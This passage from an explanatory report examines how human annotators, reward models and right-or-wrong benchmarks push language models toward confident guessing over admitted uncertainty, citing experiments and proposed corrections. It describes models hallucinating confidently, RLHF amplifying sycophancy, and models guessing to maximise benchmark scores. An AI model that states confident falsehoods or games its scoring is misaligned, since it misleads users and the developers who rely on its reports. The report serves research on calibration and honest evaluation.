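Someone who sees "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and decides to look up the answer has used the hedge well, so the low figure for weakeners doesn't show that people dislike them. In a second experiment, participants played 50 rounds, gaining a point for relying on a right answer and losing one for relying on a wrong answer. When Marvin hedged only its wrong answers, people made the right decision in 97% of rounds.

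Participants' decisions suffered for longer after Marvin was confident about wrong answers than after it hedged right ones. In one version, Marvin stated five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 rounds, and participants made the right decision 76% of the time in those rounds. After that, its wording matched its accuracy again, but they reached only 86%. When Marvin hedged five right answers, they started lower, at 66%, but then rose to 98%. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that overreliance also occurs in languages other than English.

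Hedges also helped in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), as long as they were in the right places. When the researchers added hedges to exactly the AI messages that were wrong, people accepted 34% of the wrong messages instead of 59%. Acceptance of correct messages hardly changed. When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, nearly a third of the hedged messages were correct, and no difference in acceptance was statistically significant. An annotator who has seen many misplaced hedges might reasonably stop rewarding them.

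Whether people like an admission of doubt seems to depend on what they need. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports on interviews with users of AVA, an AI tool for policy and development research. Many preferred "I don't know" to speculation in high-stakes work such as drafting policy, and some took it as a cue to rephrase their question. One participant didn't want "no answer" as an option and would have switched to Google. Annotators don't have to use the answers they rank, so they may be less aware than a policy adviser of the harm a wrong answer can do.

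### Why confident errors get through

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes errors harder to notice. They had five models write product descriptions, summaries and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to vary the tone. One instruction was to sound "cautious, defensive and uncertain", and another was to write as an authority. Annotators from Prolific marked each response for several kinds of error, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table leaves out responses that refused the request.

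| Tone | Factual errors, according to annotators | Factual errors, according to the researchers | Annotators' rate as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The annotators ranked the three tones in the opposite order to the researchers. They thought the authoritative responses had the fewest errors, but these had the most. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers knew what they were testing and based each rate on no more than about 60 responses, but a difference this large is hard to explain by chance alone. The cautious responses were also shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

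The annotators had instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they probably had little time to do it. They earned £0.60 for each pair of responses, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they made 14 judgements, checking each of the two responses for seven kinds of error, so they had about 12 seconds per judgement, including reading time.

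Annotators seem to have relied partly on their overall impression of a response. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers showed them responses the model had written for a different prompt. Annotators correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also rated them as less factual, even though they had been told to judge facts separately from the request. Someone who finds "I don't know" disappointing might similarly rate it lower on qualities unrelated to doubt.

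Hosking and colleagues also had separate groups rate the responses for assertiveness and overall quality. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.68, and the cautious responses got the lowest quality scores, which some of them deserved. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model normally gave a recipe. When instructed to be cautious, it said that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. An annotator who didn't mind uncertainty could still prefer the recipe.

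When the researchers modelled the overall scores, refusing a reasonable request lowered them more than any other error, while factual errors had much less effect. The penalty for refusing makes sense for these tasks, since a model can nearly always write a product description. But it would be a problem if annotators also penalised refusals on obscure factual questions, where declining is sometimes the best response.

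### What annotators think the model should know

An annotator who can't check an answer may rely on a belief about how good the model is. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* with a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer road. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly, but a less reliable car might go over the edge. If an annotator overestimates the car's ability and rewards the short road, training can produce a car that drives off the cliff.

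In the researchers' model, annotators judge each action by how well things would go if the system then behaved as the annotators expect. The researchers argue that annotators should picture the best behaviour that training can realistically achieve, which may be well short of perfect.

Whether an annotator should prefer a confident answer depends partly on how often they think the model is right. Suppose a question asks for a name, and two annotators think a wrong name does as much harm as a right one does good, while "I don't know" does neither. If one believes the model is right 80% of the time on such questions and the other believes it is right 3% of the time, the first should choose the name and the second should choose "I don't know", even though they have the same attitude to honesty. The first may also see "I don't know" as a failure because they expect a model trained on most of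 the web to know the answer.

Trusting the model is often sensible, because current models answer most ordinary questions correctly, but it works badly for obscure questions that look ordinary. Showing annotators more than two responses, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, partly helps. If three responses name three different people for Marlow Fen, at most one can be right, so the annotator can tell without looking anything up that the model is probably guessing.

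The direct evidence that beliefs about a system can affect preferences comes from an experiment with driving videos. Dandekar and colleagues showed one group of people a simulated car driving safely, another group the same car crashing, and a control group neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more careful one. The final analysis covered 46 people per group. Those who had seen the crash preferred careful driving more often than those who had seen the safe drive. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The experiment did not test how people judge written answers.

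### Separating taste from ability

Annotators who like honest doubt could still show a strong preference for confident errors if they can't check the answers. Suppose they choose "I don't know" whenever they notice that a name is wrong, and otherwise choose the name. The last column of the table from Hosking and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often they might notice. By that estimate, they would choose "I don't know" over a wrong name 57% of the time when the response giving the name is cautious, but only 9% of the time when it is authoritative. A reward model trained on the authoritative comparisons would learn to score the wrong name about 2.3 points above "I don't know".

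This effect could be much larger than the gap of a few percentage points that Zhou and colleagues found, so for factual questions, judges' inability to check answers is probably a bigger problem than any dislike of hedging.

Comparing responses may itself make it harder for annotators to stay undecided. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports an experiment in which people answered questions chosen so that the AI's advice would be wrong. Access to the advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to say they didn't know, whether they had asked for it or simply saw it on the screen. People with access were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones helped, but people with access still said they didn't know far less often than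 those without AI. The participants weren't annotators, but annotators also read an AI's answer before they decide what they think.

Some remedies are fairly simple. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest rating accuracy separately from other qualities, giving explicit weights when annotators must combine the ratings, and offering a "cannot judge" option that doesn't count against annotators who use it. Hosking and colleagues found that when annotators looked for specific errors first, those errors were more closely related to their overall scores. Zhou and colleagues propose training annotators to recognise a bias against uncertainty. They also consider swapping the labels on some comparisons, but warn that this could introduce new biases.

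A laboratory could find out which remedy it needs by asking its annotators to compare "I don't know" with a confident wrong name, after giving half of them the local-history page. If those with the page mostly choose "I don't know" and the others don't, the laboratory should spend its money on reference material and research time. If many still choose the wrong name after reading that Edith Garner ran the post office, the laboratory needs to change the guideline or retrain the annotators.

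## What reward models learn about uncertainty

Better guidelines and longer time limits can improve annotators' comparisons, but in RLHF the assistant learns from these only indirectly, through the scores of a reward model. A slight preference among annotators can have a large effect on the assistant by the end of training.

### How a slight lean grows

Suppose 100 annotators compare two responses that give the same wrong name for the Marlow Fen post office. "It was Thomas Reed" gets 55 votes and "I think it was Thomas Reed" gets 45. If the reward model scores the plain response $d$ points above the hedged one, the average pairwise loss is

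$$L(d) = -0.55 \ln \sigma(d) - 0.45 \ln \sigma(-d)$$

The loss is 0.693 when the scores are equal and reaches its minimum of 0.688 at a score gap of $d = \ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$. At the 5.9-point gap that Zhou and colleagues measured on unfinished responses, the loss would be 2.66. A reward model that fits these votes perfectly therefore gives the plain response only a small advantage, so the loss function itself doesn't exaggerate the annotators' preference.

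Reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of the plain response by $e^{d/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the SFT model. For an SFT model that hedges half the time, training to the exact maximum would have these effects:

| Drift penalty $\beta$ | Odds of a plain response multiplied by | Plain responses after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 73% |
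| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% |

With a weak penalty, the view of 45 annotators in 100 almost disappears from the model's behaviour. Rejection sampling can have the same effect even when the gap between scores is smaller, because it uses only their order. If four responses differed only in whether they hedged, a hedged one would rank first only when all four hedged, which would happen about 6% of the time.

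In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this for an idealised reward model and exact optimisation. Training increases a trait if responses with that trait tend to get higher scores, and strong optimisation gives the highest scores the most weight. The change is small if the starting model almost always shows the trait or almost never does. They tested the prediction on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, public reward models scored responses that agreed with the user higher on average than responses that corrected the mistake. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

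Their analysis also allows for a more hopeful case, in which annotators usually prefer plain answers but training still increases hedging. Suppose annotators compare a plain answer with ten hedged ones. They prefer the plain answer to nine of them by 55 votes to 45, but they prefer the tenth, which also explains where to find the village's records, by 95 to 5. Each of the nine scores 0.20 points below the plain answer and the tenth scores 2.94 above it, so the hedged answers score higher on average. A few very good admissions of uncertainty could therefore outweigh many that annotators mildly dislike.

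The calculation covers responses that annotators have compared, but a reward model must also score responses to prompts that no annotator has seen. Hedged answers in the training data are often wrong, so a reward model that can't check facts may treat hedging as a sign of error and score a hedged answer lower even when it is right. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes how a systematic shift in raters' judgements can persist through reward-model training and change which responses the assistant favours.

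Reward models sometimes rely on a feature more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used rewritten responses to test four reward models trained on the same collection of comparisons. The models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it only 33.7% of the time. The evidence is less clear for structure. The models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, whereas in training pairs where only one response was formatted as a list, annotators had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. But people who judged the rewritten pairs chose the structured version about as often as the models did.

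### The order the scores should follow

*One Bias After Another* sets out how a reward model that is capable of judging a task should score four kinds of answer. If $C$ is a correct answer, $I$ is an incorrect one and $U$ is an expression of uncertainty, the order is

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

For the Marlow Fen question, the right answer, "Edith Garner", should score at least as high as "I think it was Edith Garner". "I think it was Thomas Reed" should come next, and "Thomas Reed" last. Hedging can slightly lower a right answer's score and should slightly raise a wrong answer's, but never above that of a right answer. This order leaves out "I don't know", which OpenAI's first Model Spec ranked between a hedged right answer and a hedged wrong one.

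The researchers tested five reward models on questions from four benchmarks: PlausibleQA (factual questions with plausible wrong answers), GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (academic subjects) and BigBench (mixed reasoning tasks). They compared direct answers with the same answers after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Since the answer stays the same, this avoids the problem in older comparison datasets that hedged answers are also more often wrong. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the results were:

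| Reward model | Chose a hedged wrong answer over the direct version | Chose a hedged right answer over a direct wrong one | Accuracy lost by hedging the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama, 8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 points |
| Skywork, Qwen, 8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| Skywork, Qwen, 0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 points |
| Allen Institute for AI, Llama, 8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 points |

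All five reward models favoured direct wrong answers over hedged wrong ones on average, which is the reverse of the ideal order. Hedging the right answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The Skywork Llama model led a major reward-model benchmark at the time, yet it chose a direct wrong answer over a hedged right one more than half the time. The OpenAssistant model lost the least accuracy, but it had little to lose because it was right only about half the time even on direct answers.

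The results vary a lot by subject. On the factual questions in PlausibleQA, which are the closest to the Marlow Fen question, the Allen Institute's model chose the hedged version of a wrong answer 62.6% of the time, the one exception to the general pattern. All three 8-billion-parameter models also penalized hedged right answers less on PlausibleQA than on the other benchmarks. They penalized them much more in mathematics, where a hedge is less useful because a careful reader can check the calculation. Still, both 8-billion-parameter Skywork models chose direct wrong answers over hedged ones on more than three quarters of the PlausibleQA questions, so the bias isn't confined to mathematics.

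The experiment can't show why the reward models score hedged answers lower. Annotators may have disliked hedges, or the models may have learned from the comparisons that hedged answers tend to be wrong. The experiment also used only one rather clumsy hedge, and the scores for "possibly" or a plain "I don't know" could differ.

### Confidence stated as a number

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar bias towards high stated confidence. They took pairs of preferred and rejected responses from a reward-model benchmark and added a random confidence score to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). They also told the reward model what the scale meant.

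The most informative test compared two copies of the same response that differed only in their confidence scores. A reward model has some reason to favour the confident copy of a good response, but it should favour the low-confidence copy of a bad one. The reward models consistently favoured high confidence in both cases. When the researchers gave the rejected response high confidence and the preferred response low confidence, the models chose the rejected response much more often than before.

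Leng and colleagues then compared assistants before and after preference training. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the SFT models stated a range of confidence levels, while the preference-trained versions mostly stated levels near the top of the scale. This fits the idea that the assistants learned the reward models' bias, but the comparison alone can't prove it, because preference training changes many things at once.

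### Removing the hedging direction

One repair changes how a finished reward model computes its scores. As the model reads a prompt and response, it produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and its last step turns the final list, $h$, into a score. *One Bias After Another* describes how to find and remove the part of $h$ that represents hedging:

1. Take a set of questions and answers, and write each answer with and without the hedge.
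2. Record the final activations for every version.
3. Subtract the average for the direct answers from the average for the hedged ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, $p$.
4. For each new response, remove the part of $h$ that lies along $p$ before computing the score.

The last step uses the formula

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

Here $p^\top h$ measures how strongly the activations point in the hedging direction, and $\alpha$ sets how much of that to remove. Suppose $p^\top h$ is 2 for a hedged answer and 0 for its direct version, and each unit lowers the reward by 1.5 points. The hedge then lowers the reward by 3 points. Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the whole penalty, and $\alpha = 0.5$ removes half.

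The method worked well against the penalty on right answers. After the correction, hedging changed average accuracy by less than 4 points for every model, and by less than 2 for all but the OpenAssistant model. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

The corrected models also scored hedged answers more sensibly. On PlausibleQA, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork Qwen model had originally scored a direct right answer above its hedged version 95% of the time when it could identify the right answer, and 79% of the time when it couldn't. After the correction, these figures fell to 72% and 32%, so the model now usually scored the hedged version higher when it couldn't identify the right answer.

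The correction was less successful with wrong answers. On average, the models chose the hedged version of a wrong answer 46% to 70% of the time, up from 5% to 34%, but an ideal model would always choose it. Subtracting a direction can stop a hedge from counting against a response, but it doesn't give the reward model the facts it needs to recognize a wrong answer, such as the fact that Thomas Reed never ran the post office.

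A related correction for responses labeled with low, medium or high confidence had mixed results. The researchers measured how well the confidence label each reward model favoured matched its accuracy, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Applying the full correction raised the figure for the larger Skywork Qwen model from 0.18 to 0.39 but lowered it for the Skywork Llama model from 0.35 to 0.13. The Llama model's scores for confidence seem to have contained useful information, which the correction removed along with the bias. Applying half the correction left the Llama model's figure unchanged.

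In 257 RewardBench2 cases where the hedging correction changed the reward model's choice, GPT-5.1 rated the newly chosen responses as more uncertain than the old ones, at 3.3 versus 2.4 out of 10. This confirms that the correction works outside the original test questions, but not that the extra uncertainty was justified.

### Calibrating the reward during training

Leng and colleagues tried two other repairs, both based on PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model before using it. Each preferred response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$ appears once with a high confidence score $h$ and once with a low one $l$, and the reward model minimises

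$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(y_c,h)-r(y_c,l)\big) - \ln \sigma\big(r(y_r,l)-r(y_r,h)\big)$$

The first term teaches it to reward high confidence in preferred responses, and the second teaches it to reward low confidence in rejected ones.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. A program removes the stated confidence from the response, obtains a score $\hat r$ for what remains, and compares it with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores. With confidence $s$ between 0 and 1, the final reward is

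$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

If the average score is 1, a response that scores 2 gets a reward of 2.8 when it states 90% confidence and 1.2 when it states 10%. A response that scores 0 gets −0.8 at 90% confidence and 0.8 at 10%. Higher confidence therefore raises the reward for responses that score above average and lowers it for those that score below.

The table shows the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy in percentage points, for Llama 3 8B when it answered without writing out its reasoning:

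| Test | SFT | Ordinary PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 9.3 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.8 | 17.3 | 12.1 | 12.9 |
| Professional knowledge | 43.1 | 40.8 | 38.5 | 39.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.1 | 42.5 | 39.9 | 44.3 |
| Object counting | 50.5 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 86.1 | 88.4 | 83.9 | 86.4 |

PPO-M had the lowest error on all six tests, and PPO-C beat ordinary PPO on five. Neither method noticeably lowered the model's scores on general conversation benchmarks. When the model wrote out its reasoning on GSM8K, switching from ordinary PPO to PPO-M reduced the error from 25.7 to 19.1 points and raised accuracy from 73.9% to 77.0%.

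Ordinary PPO had a lower calibration error than the SFT model on four of the six tests. On each of those four, accuracy rose by more than the error fell, so the model probably became slightly more confident as well as more accurate. The lower error therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that RLHF makes models overconfident, because a single figure for calibration error doesn't show whether confidence rose.

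Most of the remaining calibration errors were still large. On GSM8K without written reasoning, the PPO-M model was right 12% of the time, and its calibration error of 84 points means it was extremely confident. The repairs also didn't consistently help the model distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On SciQ, the chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 65% with ordinary PPO to 61% with PPO-M, although it rose on some other tests. Part of the improvement may therefore come from lower confidence on every question, which helps an overconfident model on average but doesn't show users which answers to check.

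Neither method needs a list of correct answers, which makes both easier to use. They treat a preferred or high-scoring response as correct. If annotators chose "Thomas Reed" because they couldn't check it, PPO-M would teach the reward model to favour high confidence in that name. If the reward model scored the name above average, PPO-C would give the assistant extra reward for expressing high confidence in it.

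### When one repair causes another bias

Developers usually correct reward models for one bias at a time, and correcting one can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning, subtracting reward for every token to keep its responses short. This penalty also discourages hedging, because hedges take extra words. With the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170. Average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%.

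Training without the length penalty left the assistant's stated confidence at its original level, even though it used the same Skywork Llama reward model that lost 27.1 points of accuracy when the right answer was hedged. A bias in a reward model therefore doesn't always reach the assistant. The assistant was already instruction-tuned, and the training was fairly short and penalised drift, which may have left little room for change. Longer training or a different starting model could give another result.

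Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful repair from one that has moved the bias elsewhere. Even knowing the true quality of every response isn't enough, because training changes the responses the assistant writes. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift. They recommend training assistants with the repaired reward model, or at least using it to choose among newly sampled responses, and measuring length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. The activation-based correction for hedging also needs this kind of test, since its main results come from scoring prepared answers.

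### Why vague answers can score well

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favour vague answers more than people do, which seems odd if the models also penalise uncertainty. For each of 100 questions about language processing research, they had GPT-4o write one answer that explained a few points in depth and another that mentioned many without detail. The reward models chose the vague answer about 61% of the time, and their choices differed from the human majority's on slightly more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. Three judge models, of the kind developers also use to filter training data, showed a similar bias.

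Three of the researchers made the human judgements, because the questions required specialist knowledge. Ordinary annotators might have liked the vague answers more. The vague answer that the paper excerpts is also divided under many short headings, so the reward models may have scored it highly partly because of its structure.

In this study, though, "vague" means broad and shallow. Another example is "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." That sentence contains four claims and no doubt at all. Specificity and confidence are separate qualities, so a response to the Marlow Fen question can combine them in four ways:

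| | Stated flatly | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | "Edith Garner ran it." | "I think it was Edith Garner." |
| Vague | "Village post offices were often run by respected local people." | "It may have been someone local." |

*One Bias After Another* compares the two responses in the top row, while Bharadwaj and colleagues compare the two on the left. Both findings can be true, because a reward model could score the flat, vague response highest and the specific, hedged one lowest. Both biases favour responses that make it hard for a reader to see what the language model doesn't know. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may escape criticism because they are harder to prove false.

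A calibrated admission of uncertainty is more useful than either vague response. A hedged name gives the user something to check, and "I don't know" at least lets them know to look elsewhere. The sentence about respected local people does neither. A developer who measured only hedges or false claims would miss this problem.

To correct the bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models on 1,000 new comparisons in which a good response beat a deliberately vague version of a worse one. The models then chose vague answers about 30 percentage points less often, and their disagreement with people fell by about 23 points. But "I don't know" also contains no specific details, so a reward model that learned to mark down every response without details would penalise honest abstentions too. A developer using this method would need to include comparisons in which "I don't know" beats a specific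 wrong name.

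## Grading rules that punish or reward "I don't know"

Developers use benchmark scores to decide which training examples, reward models and training methods to keep. If a benchmark scores "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, a model that guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains, and a developer who chooses by score will keep the model that guesses. Careful annotators can't prevent this, because developers make that choice after the annotators have finished.

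*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this point central to its explanation of hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models state with confidence. The paper argues that pretraining produces a model that makes some false statements, and that right-or-wrong grading then gives developers a reason to leave many of them in place. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. Nature published a revised version in 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

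### Why pretraining produces false statements

The first step holds even if the training text contains no errors and includes plenty of "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them:

1. Take a set of statements, half of them true ones from the same source as the training text and half false ones picked at random.
2. Count a statement as "true" if the base model gives it a probability above a cutoff, which is 1 divided by the number of possible false statements.
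3. Measure how often this test gets a statement wrong.

They prove that a model that does badly on this test must also write falsehoods:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is false, $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is the share of statements that the test gets wrong, and $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know"), so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny. The last term, $\delta$, measures a form of miscalibration, the difference between the frequency of statements the model rates above the cutoff in its own output and their frequency in real text. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because if the two frequencies differed, scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down would lower the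 loss.

A good model can tell correct spellings from wrong ones because spelling follows patterns, so it rarely makes spelling mistakes. But birthdays follow no pattern, and a model that has never seen someone's birthday can't tell the right date from the wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such gaps a model has with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact from the same source will be missing from the sample. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

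In the proof, a model may memorise everything in its training text, including the one page that names Edith Garner, and still make these errors, because they concern people and villages that never appear in the text. The proof uses the facts seen once only to estimate how many such people and villages there are. Real models also fail to retain some facts they saw, which adds further errors.

The bound is useful only for large collections of facts, because it subtracts a correction of $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training examples. With 100 million birthday facts, the correction is about 1.5 percentage points and the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18%, ignoring $\delta$. With 10,000 facts, the correction is about 90 points, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any minimum error rate.

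A model could avoid all these errors by saying "I don't know" whenever it lacked the fact. Pretraining discourages this because the model would then abstain more often than its training text does, and so predict that text less well. Later training stages don't have to match the text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, therefore rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) claim to prove that they are inevitable in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. But their first proof defines the correct output for some input as something other than what the model gives, so even "I don't know" could count as a hallucination. If hallucinating means stating a falsehood, that proof doesn't rule out a model that avoids it by abstaining.

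### What a guess is worth

Right-or-wrong grading gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. If a model is 60% sure of an answer, guessing earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing still scores higher at 3%, the chance that the base model in the Marlow Fen example names Edith Garner.

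A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points and the model is right with probability $p$, answering earns on average

$$p - L(1-p)$$

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Average score of a guess at 60% confidence | Answer only if more confident than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 50% |
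| 3 | −0.6 | 75% |
| 9 | −3.0 | 90% |

(The 2025 version of the paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3, as does the Nature version.) A benchmark could create the same incentive without negative scores by giving partial credit for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

The size of the penalty for a wrong answer matters most for facts that a model partly remembers. At 3% confidence, any penalty above about 0.03 points makes "I don't know" the better reply. At 60% confidence, the penalty has to exceed 1.5 points, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it should be that high.

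### Ten influential evaluations

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten evaluations from four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025 to find out how common right-or-wrong grading is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included multiple-choice science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics, programming tasks (SWE-bench) and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions across many subjects. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but its main ranking uses accuracy.

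The exception was WildBench, in which a judge model scores replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. So "I don't know" would probably earn some points, but fewer than a reply that made something up. WildBench may therefore encourage a model to answer even when its answer is certain to be wrong.

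Ten evaluations is a small sample, and one of the leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. The larger collections behind the leaderboards also include tests where "I don't know" is the right answer, such as one about which of two people fleeing a bombing probably planted the bomb. But Kalai and colleagues picked leaderboards for their influence, and Google and OpenAI have published results on many of the ten evaluations when presenting new models.

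Two OpenAI models show how much the choice of score can matter. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two rows of the table apply the formula above to their results:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Score per 100 questions, no penalty | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Score per 100 questions, 1-point penalty | −4.8 | −56.2 |

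On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, both score below a model that always abstains, but GPT-5-mini's score is much closer to zero.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Many researchers have proposed penalties for wrong answers, usually in separate hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues think such tests can't outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing. They propose adding penalties to the established benchmarks and stating them in each question, which they call an open rubric. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high, as students do in exams.

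They tested the idea with a simple way to reduce errors. A model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. These are the results on SimpleQA when the question didn't mention any scoring rule:

| Model | Accuracy without the check | Accuracy with it | Score with a 1-point penalty, without the check | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 43 | 52 |
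| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 7 | 14 |

A developer would reject the check for all four models if they scored only accuracy, but would adopt it for all four if they subtracted a point for each error. When the question stated the grading rule, the check improved the score at every penalty, including zero. With no penalty, the model had no reason to abstain, so the researchers changed the procedure and had it pick the better of its two answers. The improvement in that case is less impressive, because a second attempt would be expected to help a little.

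Stating a one-point penalty helped even without the check, raising GPT-5's score from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check. They would have done better to abstain from every question, so they were still overconfident even with the penalty stated.

### How much do benchmarks explain?

This experiment shows that grading can change which method looks better, but it doesn't measure how much public benchmarks have changed the models that companies release. The proof that guessing is optimal, which Kalai and colleagues call trivial, applies to a test-taker who wants the highest score. A model in training isn't planning for a leaderboard, so benchmarks can affect it only if developers use those scores to choose data, methods or versions, or train on rewards that follow the same rule. The researchers say that developers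 do in effect optimise scores throughout the process, which is plausible, but nobody has published an estimate of the effect.

Companies also train on private rewards, which they can design however they like. This weakens the case against public leaderboards, but private rewards may have the same fault. Right-or-wrong rewards from a program train models to guess even if nobody publishes the scores. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions and was less accurate than the company's o4-mini. Right-or-wrong benchmarks made that choice look worse than it was, so the release suggests that developers have some freedom to go against them.

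A company might also avoid abstention because customers want answers. If people leave for a competitor whose model always gives a name, a better benchmark won't bring them back. The evidence on users is mixed. Voters in chat comparisons mildly disfavor admitted uncertainty, but some of the policy researchers who used AVA preferred "I don't know" to speculation. The harm from an error also depends on the question. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. In programming, a wrong attempt may do very little harm if the user can test it right away. No single penalty suits all of these cases, so there is good reason to state the penalty in each question.

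Users rarely state a grading rule, as the researchers acknowledge. Someone who asks who ran the Marlow Fen post office in 1931 won't add that a wrong name loses three points. A model could follow every stated rule and still guess in ordinary conversations, where it has to work out from context how much an error matters. Benchmarks without a stated rule would test that skill better, provided their designers chose sensible penalties for each question.

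### Rewarding honest confidence

A penalty for wrong answers leaves a model with two options, answering or abstaining, and gives no credit for a well-placed hedge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state a confidence with every answer and rewarded it for being right about both. With $c = 1$ for a right answer, $c = 0$ for a wrong one and a stated confidence of $q$, the reward is

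$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The first term is ordinary right-or-wrong grading. The second is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since the 1950s. A right answer with 90% confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%.

Honest confidence earns the most on average. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the average reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

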